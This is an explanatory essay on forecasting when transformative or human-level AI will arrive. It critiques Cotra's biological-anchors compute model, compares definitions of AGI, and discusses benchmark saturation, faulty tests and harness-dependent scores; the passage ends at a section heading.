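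*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* called the draft the most useful report on the subject so far but doubted that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. The draft's estimates of the training compute threshold covered more than 20 orders of magnitude.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky thought no forecast of this kind could work. In his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate available computing power from a graph. Knowledge about building minds is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Cotra's anchors are estimates of this last quantity for the knowledge of 2020.

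He illustrated the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the Earth would be destroyed unless they knew the current minimum.

He first disputed the assumption that an AI system would need about as much computation as a brain. He was confident that someone who understood minds well could build one that used fewer operations. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A fast processor can imitate slow parallel work by doing it in sequence, but slow parallel parts can't in general imitate a long sequence of fast steps. Neurons are also noisier and less precise than transistors. Biology is often inefficient, especially at things it began doing only recently, such as general intelligence.

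Cotra assumed the opposite, that a system built with 2020 methods would need somewhat more computation than a brain. She relied partly on Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts, which found that machines tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. This is evidence about what engineers usually achieve, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about what a builder with much better knowledge could achieve. Both could be right, and the threshold would then depend on how quickly engineers gain that knowledge.

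Yudkowsky was even more dismissive of estimates based on evolution. He regarded repeating evolution as a method that would take an enormous amount of compute, and whose main attraction was that it required no idea of how to design a mind. Such an estimate might show how much compute AI researchers would need if they knew nothing about designing one, but they already know something about it.

He also thought Cotra's own route would probably fail. He expected a network with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained by the methods of the time, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. The first successful system might work so differently that her parameter counts and horizons wouldn't apply to it. He challenged anyone who measured algorithmic progress as a saving in FLOP to reproduce modern results with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times the computing power, which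 is roughly the saving that Cotra's assumed rate implies for 2006 to 2020.

His remaining objection was that people almost never predict the timing of a new invention correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then. People foresaw nuclear weapons and powered flight, but did not predict that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. He accepted that AGI would probably arrive at some point, since brains prove that general intelligence is possible, but knowing this does not give anyone a basis for predicting the date.

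Later events have counted against his doubts about scaling. Astral Codex Ten's review finds that performance has mostly kept improving predictably with computing power and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The main exception it notes is a jump around 2024, when developers began letting models do more computation before answering. But a method can keep improving for years without anyone learning how much more computation it needs to reach a transformative level, so his objection about the threshold is still unanswered.

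### Reading the forecast as a bound

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI the way the model assumes. He valued the model because it could still suggest a date by which such AI was likely to exist.

Suppose that training one enormous network would produce transformative AI and would take at most a certain number of FLOP. Once a developer can afford that much compute, transformative AI is possible, and a method that needs less compute could only have made it possible sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky's claim that a mind can run on less computation than a brain is not an objection, because it makes an early date more likely.

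The argument depends on the compute-heavy route working. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to existing designs probably would work, given that much computing power and decades of further innovation. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and if he was right, the number of FLOP doesn't set a limit on the date at all.

Cotra's evolution anchor is meant to serve as an upper limit on the compute needed for human-level AI, since evolution did produce human intelligence. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) pointed out that Cotra counted the computation in animals' neurons but left out their environment, which anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. He didn't know how much computation this would add but thought it could be many orders of magnitude, which would make the anchor much less useful as a limit.

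Cotra acknowledged that she might have underestimated how much computation evolution used, but she expected training to need much less. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than she attributed to one second of animal life on Earth. If AI research were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. Evolution also involved far larger populations than necessary, and which animals were selected often depended more on luck than ability. These points make her estimate more plausible as an upper limit on training computation, but they don't prove it.

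If the model gives only a latest plausible date, the best guess should be earlier than its median of 2052. Cotra still treated the output as a rough central estimate, because she saw errors in both directions. She thought its probabilities were too high for the next few years, when testing or regulation might delay a system that developers could already afford to train, and too low for later decades, because researchers would probably have found another way to build one by then.

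### The parameters that decided the date

Astral Codex Ten reports a different criticism from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that, for all its detail, the model mostly amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing power keeps growing for long enough, developers can eventually reach any compute threshold, even the amount needed to repeat evolution. He also noticed that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition. Cotra had acknowledged this, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

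Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result depended on one or two numbers. The anchors have surprisingly little influence on the median, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result.

Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revised version of her 2020 model. He added the possibility that AI systems could speed up their own improvement by taking over part of AI research. This moved the model's median to 2043, about ten years earlier than the original.

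In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020, and most of what he found also applies to Cotra's. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, because developers used 3.6 times as much physical computing power each year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing, but they had ignored the growing length of training runs and expected algorithms to become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

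Astral Codex Ten puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson had expected at 3.6-fold a year. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^35, close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, is twelve orders of magnitude higher:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Year reached from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as Astral Codex Ten says they assumed | 22 | 2042 |
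| 8.3-fold, with only algorithms corrected | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, as measured | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress accounts for more than eight of the ten years between the first row and the last. This fits Alexander's judgement that correcting one parameter would have brought the forecast close to current expectations.

The growth factor of 3.6 may be too high for Cotra's own assumptions. Astral Codex Ten gives the same number for the measured growth in physical computing power, and that rate puts the threshold ten years before her median. At the 2.5-fold growth implied by Epoch AI's summary, compute takes 30 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude and reaches the threshold in 2050. If she assumed something closer to that, the growth rate moved the date by about 18 years instead of 10.

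Spending also hasn't slowed as Cotra expected. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, compared with Cotra's 1.4-fold for spending on a single training run. The comparison is imperfect because the companies' totals also include experiments and serving customers. Faster growth would also bring spending to her limit of 1% of GDP sooner. After that, only cheaper hardware and better algorithms would increase effective compute, by about fourfold a year if hardware prices follow her trend and algorithms keep improving at the measured rate.

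According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median. The review quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who says the model was overconfident because Cotra used wide distributions for the threshold but single values for important growth rates. The final range therefore looked wide but left out uncertainty about those growth rates, which turned out to matter most.

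### What the corrected date leaves untested

The faster growth rate makes the choice of anchor matter less. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, with growth held constant and no limits on any trend, developers would reach the anchors' medians in these years:

| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
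| Genome | 2046 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

The choice between the lifetime and evolution anchors moves the date by 32 years at the slowest growth rate and by 12 at the fastest. Measuring growth doesn't bring the anchors themselves any closer together, because it provides no evidence about which of them is right.

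Grok 4's training in 2025, the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after 2020, matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^29 FLOP, ten times the lifetime anchor's median. Yet the world economy has not begun to double every two and a half years, the growth rate that Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, but it isn't decisive, because adoption takes time and Cotra's distribution for the anchor had a long tail of higher values. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5% in her forecast.

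The short-horizon anchor is harder to judge. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, Grok 4's training run falls short of that anchor's median by a factor of about 80. If it grows tenfold a year, the central guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, the run is equivalent to 5 × 10^31 FLOP and has passed the median.

Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a system needs in training, not the length of the tasks it can complete once trained. Astral Codex Ten conflates the two when it argues that the short horizon is already ruled out because AI systems can now complete most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. Cotra considered it possible that skills learned over short horizons would carry over to long tasks. If they do, a system that works for hours without help is no evidence that its training needed long horizons.

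Alexander finds the corrected forecast somewhat encouraging, because its date of 2030 fits what many forecasters now expect. But nobody can use those expectations to check the threshold, since the event they predict hasn't happened. They also aren't fully independent of the model. Epoch AI's summary describes Cotra's report as a likely major influence on many AI safety researchers, so some forecasters may agree with it because they learned to think about the question in her terms. Alexander says it is still hard to tell whether the anchors came out close to the right value because the method works or by luck.

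The measured growth rate makes the model easier to test. If growth continues at that rate, developers will pass even the evolution anchor's median in about 2037. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the threshold may be higher than the anchors suggest, a possibility to which Cotra gave a 10% probability, or something other than computing power may be holding it back.

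## What counts as human-level capability

A forecast of transformative AI or AGI can fail only if people can agree on whether the event has happened. In September 2026 they couldn't agree about AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. This was his second such announcement of the year, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, 2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive (Fortune, 2026). *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, accepted Huang's conclusion but said his claim sounded like marketing. It also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Further tests of Astra wouldn't have settled the argument, because the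 participants hadn't agreed on what it had to do to count as AGI.

### Five choices behind the phrase

"Human-level" leaves open which humans a machine has to match, on which tasks, at what cost, how reliably, and whether physical work counts. Each choice can change whether the same system qualifies. For example, a system might solve problems in research mathematics but be unable to do a company's monthly expenses, which requires collecting receipts, matching them to card payments and asking colleagues about any that are missing.

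This system is far better than a median adult at mathematics but worse at expenses. Compared with professionals, it may match mathematicians but is still behind clerks. Some definitions set a standard that no single person could meet. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one that requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

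The list of tasks matters just as much. If mathematics and office work count equally, the system passes half the list. If each task is weighted by the number of people who do it for a living, the system's failure at expenses counts far more than its success at mathematics, because very few people are research mathematicians. If the list includes only problems that experts find difficult, it leaves out expenses.

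Suppose instead that the system can do the expenses, but only by making many attempts that use $1,000 of computing. A clerk who takes two hours at $30 an hour costs $60. The system passes with no cost limit or under Muehlhauser's limit of 10,000 times the worker's cost, but fails under the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times, which is $300 here. If the cost of computing halved every year, the system would meet the $300 limit after 1.7 years and match the clerk's $60 after 4.1.

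A system may need to be much more reliable for routine office work than for mathematics. If it finds a correct proof on 5% of its attempts, and a proof checker can pick out a correct one, 60 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of solving the problem. If it gets each step of an expense report right 95% of the time, and nobody checks the steps, a 20-step report is entirely correct only 36% of the time.

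Finally, some of the receipts may be on paper in a colleague's desk. Fetching them counts as part of the task if the definition covers whole jobs, but not if it is limited to digital work. The main definitions of human-level AI specify only some of these choices, so whoever applies them has to make the rest.

### Imitation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Turing thought the conversation could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The measure is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. If the interrogator can't tell the two apart, the win rate should be about 50%.

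Turing also expected that in about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The machine would therefore win at least 30% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a three-party Turing test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator had five minutes to talk to a person and an AI system on a split screen. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B played with and without instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. GPT-4o and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA served as baselines.

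| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona, interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, they picked it only half as often, which would still have met Turing's 30% standard. Whether the model passes therefore depends on its instructions and the pass mark.

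A year earlier, an easier test design had given a less clear result. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to only one partner, either a person or a machine. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans. GPT-4 therefore passed if it only had to reach 50%, but not if it had to be judged human as often as the people were.

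The interrogators in the 2025 Turing test games rarely tested what Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human, so a system that could solve research mathematics would have to hide that ability to pass. Interrogators would also be unlikely to ask it to do routine work such as expenses.

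Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems and is not a direct test of intelligence. They don't think the models won by tricks alone, because each one had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Longer conversations, expert interrogators or payment for correct answers might make the test harder, but each change would also create a new threshold with its own date to forecast.

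### Reward and learning

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't refer to humans at all. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), makes this precise. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that awards points. The agent's intelligence is its average reward over all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

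```
intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of  2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) = total reward that π can expect in μ, between 0 and 1
K(μ)    = length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ
```

An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts 1/1,024 as much. A system that is good at mathematics and bad at expenses would get credit for both, weighted by the complexity of the tasks rather than by how much people care about them.

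Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Running a computer longer can bring its estimate closer to the true value, but the user can't tell how close. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The definition also doesn't specify where humans are on the scale, so a forecaster can't use it to set a threshold.

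Even the weights are disputed. Legg and Hutter justified them with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring skill without considering how a system acquired it. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. AlphaStar, for example, played StarCraft at a professional level but learned far less efficiently than human professionals, because it needed much more practice than the few years they need.

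Chollet's formal definition also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so in practice he measures learning with puzzles that people find easy and that developers can't prepare for in detail. In the latest set, ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal (Fortune, 2026). Researchers can set the human level by giving people the same puzzles. But a system could learn puzzles as quickly as a person and still fail at the expenses, where much of the difficulty is keeping track of colleagues' replies over several weeks.

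### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems on performance and breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the performance levels. A "Competent" general system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms all humans. A forecast of human-level AI could refer to the Competent, Expert or Virtuoso level.

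The imaginary mathematics system might be a Virtuoso in a narrow field without being Competent in general. A general system has to handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", as quoted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). That excludes the trip to fetch a receipt but doesn't specify which tasks are in the range or how many a system may fail. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who proposed five degrees of breadth instead of classing every system as either narrow or general.

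The most detailed list of abilities comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. To count as AGI under their definition, a system must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results. It has ten abilities, each worth 10% of an AGI Score:

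| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

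GPT-5's profile is close to the imaginary case. The model scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day or applying a format agreed during the week. Many routine office tasks need this ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because a system can use one ability to make up for a weakness in another. A model with no lasting memory can reread all its past conversations before each reply, which works for a while but becomes expensive and unreliable over days or weeks. Morris and colleagues judge only results, so they would accept this workaround whenever it got the task done. The two approaches could therefore give different dates for when the same system reached human level, if its developers found a good substitute for lasting memory before they gave it the real thing.

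As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd expects that the later GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools and stored notes. This is a prediction, not a measurement, and it depends on counting the harness as part of the system.

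*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the list of abilities in advance stops anyone from quietly dropping one after seeing a system fail at it. But the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. The scores also involve judgement, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying one fixed test. They expect different graders to reach different totals.

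The score that counts as human-level is also uncertain. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, so an ordinary well-educated adult might score lower. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance and proposes its own list of abilities an AGI should match.

### Economic definitions

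Other definitions are based on paid work rather than abilities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't specify how much the systems can cost, how reliable they must be, or which humans they must outperform.

Definitions that include cost are stricter. Expert surveys are often about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from Replacement AI, a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and so cheaply that human labour becomes economically obsolete. The imaginary mathematics system might replace some mathematicians, but it wouldn't meet either standard.

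Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so it doesn't have to resemble a human. Cotra's economic threshold amounts to growth of about 32% a year, compared with the usual rate of under 3%. A system that can't handle expenses could qualify if its mathematics led to enough new technology.

People can observe these events only after they are well under way. One year of very fast growth might be a recovery from a recession, and a doubling at Cotra's rate takes two and a half years. Statistics on output and employment also come out after the period they describe.

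The dates depend on adoption as well as capability. Firms must reorganise their work, customers must accept the results, and regulators may have to approve them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions. Suppose AI could do most paid work by 2035 but took another 15 years to replace the workers. Human-level AI would then arrive in 2035 under a definition based on capability, but in 2050 under one based on replacement.

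For years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. Willison (2026) collected the versions of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, a total of about $100 billion.

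A profit threshold is easier to check than a list of mental abilities, but it doesn't measure those abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone makes billions of dollars without being intelligent. A very capable system could also earn little if competition from equally good systems pushed prices down. And the reported wording referred to the ability to generate profits, so someone might still have had to judge whether OpenAI's systems had that ability before they earned the profits.

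In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but on 27 April they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 and OpenAI's payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. The companies now rely on calendar dates, which don't require anyone to decide whether AGI has been reached.

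### The definitions as metrics

The table below applies the four tests of a metric to each kind of definition.

| Definition | Measurable now | Human level on the scale | Trend that others can check | Threshold brings the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Yes, as a win rate | Yes, about 50% | Weak, because designs and prompts differ | No |
| Universal intelligence | Only roughly | No | No | Unknown |
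| Efficiency in learning skills | In part, with puzzles | Yes, if people take the same test | Yes, within one set of puzzles | Unproven |
| Levels of AGI | Only once someone chooses the tasks | Yes, as a percentile | No, because the levels are coarse | For non-physical work, if the tasks are representative |
| Profile of abilities | Yes, with some judgement | Roughly, at 100% | Two models so far | For mental abilities, but not necessarily for jobs |
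| Replacing workers at a price | In part, job by job | Yes, as a worker's output and wage | Slow, and mixed with adoption | Yes, by definition |
| Transformative AI | Yes, as economic growth | No | Yes, but it gives no date | Yes, by definition |
| $100 billion in profits | Yes, in company accounts | No | Yes, but it depends on prices and costs | No |

The Turing test meets the first two criteria, but GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025 and people were still arguing about AGI in late 2026. Economic growth has the opposite problem, because growth of 32% a year would certainly matter, but extrapolating growth of 3% never reaches it. Forecasters who want a date for transformative AI therefore need some other quantity that is already rising, such as the computing power Cotra used.

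The profile of abilities comes closest to passing all four tests. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses it to make a dated forecast. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott reasoned that ordinary engineering would probably fix every weakness except long-term memory storage, which would need a breakthrough. The forecast is explicit enough to check, but it depends on adding up scores for ten very different abilities.

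### Adding uneven abilities into one score

Equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should earn nine points towards general intelligence for scoring 90% on speed. The weight on memory storage decides how much this failure matters. In the examples below, the other nine abilities share the remaining weight equally:

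| Weight on memory storage | Score with no memory storage and full marks elsewhere | Memory mark needed for a total of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 75% |

Halving the weight from 10% to 5% would let a system reach 95% without the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott think is necessary. At a threshold of 100%, the system needs full marks in everything, so the weights don't matter and the date depends only on whichever ability comes last.

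The weights also change the apparent speed of progress. The score rose from 27% for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 57% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and a straight line through those two points reaches 95% in 2028. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20%, the scores would be 41% and 74%, and the line would reach 95% in 2027. If each counted for 5%, the scores would be 20% and 49%, and the line would reach 95% in 2029.

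None of these lines is a good forecast. GPT-5 gained 11 of its 30 extra points in those three abilities, which can add only one more point, so further progress has to come mostly from other abilities. Storing memories, retrieving them, and speed didn't improve at all. If every ability continued at its own past rate, the total would stop at 77%, short of 95%. The same data therefore give either 2028 or no date, depending on whether the forecaster adds up the scores before or after extrapolating them.

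Leaving an ability out of a measure of human-level capability gives it a weight of zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its score for generality to sensory and motor ability. A machine with every mental ability and no physical ones could score 100% on the first scale, but no more than 50% on the second.

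Combining the scores differently can keep strengths from cancelling out weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the AGI Score is an ordinary average and proposes a measure based on coherence instead. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 0% with no change in its abilities. Zero seems too harsh for a system with full marks in two abilities, but 57% doesn't show that it has no lasting memory.

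The usual reply is to report a separate score for each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing these scores along with the total, because a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. Readers can then see which abilities have reached the human level without having to agree on how to weight them.

A profile gives up to ten dates instead of one, and some abilities may have no date. To get a single year, a forecaster needs a rule for combining them. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) keeps the scores separate and requires a system to pass a threshold in every family of abilities. This avoids weighting the scores, but someone still has to choose the families and thresholds, and the date is when a system passes the last threshold.

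Some purposes don't require forecasting a single year for human-level AI. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could carry out complex cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they note that such systems may arrive before or after AGI. Someone preparing for cyberattacks needs a forecast of the abilities those attacks require, whether or not the same system can do ordinary office work.

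## Test scores and task lengths as measures of distance

The AGI Score gives a forecaster only two data points, for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare AI systems, give many more, because developers publish scores for almost every new model. If human level corresponded to fixed scores on these benchmarks, anyone could measure how far today's systems are from it and how fast the gap is closing.

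### Benchmarks and their ceilings

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of problems a system solves, so it can't rise above 100. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how researchers publish a test, AI systems soon get almost everything right, and someone writes a harder test whose scores aren't comparable to the old ones. Nobody can extrapolate these scores to the AI of 2035, because the tests that would challenge it don't exist yet.

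FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, went through this cycle in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems. The score didn't settle whether Astra was AGI, which Huang and Marcus were arguing about that same month.

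The human level on this scale isn't obvious either, because it depends on who takes the test. Someone who isn't a research mathematician would presumably score close to zero, while a large enough team of specialists might solve every problem.

Even where the human level is known, a percentage score is a poor measure of the distance to it. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that someone who gets six answers out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. A score of zero rarely means that a system has no ability, and slower gains near 100% don't show that AI has stopped improving. Lewis thinks scores can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another.

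Errors in a benchmark may also put the top of its scale in the wrong place. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had test cases that reject correct solutions.

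At least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, have faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that had memorised the expected answers could score higher, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Extending the trend to 100% therefore would not predict when models will program perfectly.

### One model with two harnesses

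Unlike FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's puzzle sets, has results from a large group of ordinary people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play its games without instructions. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, and an AI system loses points if it needs more.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and published the results on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different settings of how much the model reasons:

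| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many news reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored in the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, says that TNW's own coverage did the same. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

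OpenAI had complained about the test conditions two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

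Both harnesses have a reasonable purpose. ARC Prize wants to test every company's models under the same simple conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with them. OpenAI wants to test a model as its customers use it. The Provider Adapter may be fairer in one respect for comparing models with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago.

The human level on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how it is defined. People solved every game, which suggests a level of 100%, but OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%, presumably because many players didn't finish. Astra's 62.7% falls between the two, so the date for reaching human level depends on which figure is used, even under the same harness. The comparison is rough because Astra played a different set of games and OpenAI has an interest in the result.

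Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient for longer, and accepts that Astra has overtaken them on this measure. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Putting many tests on one scale

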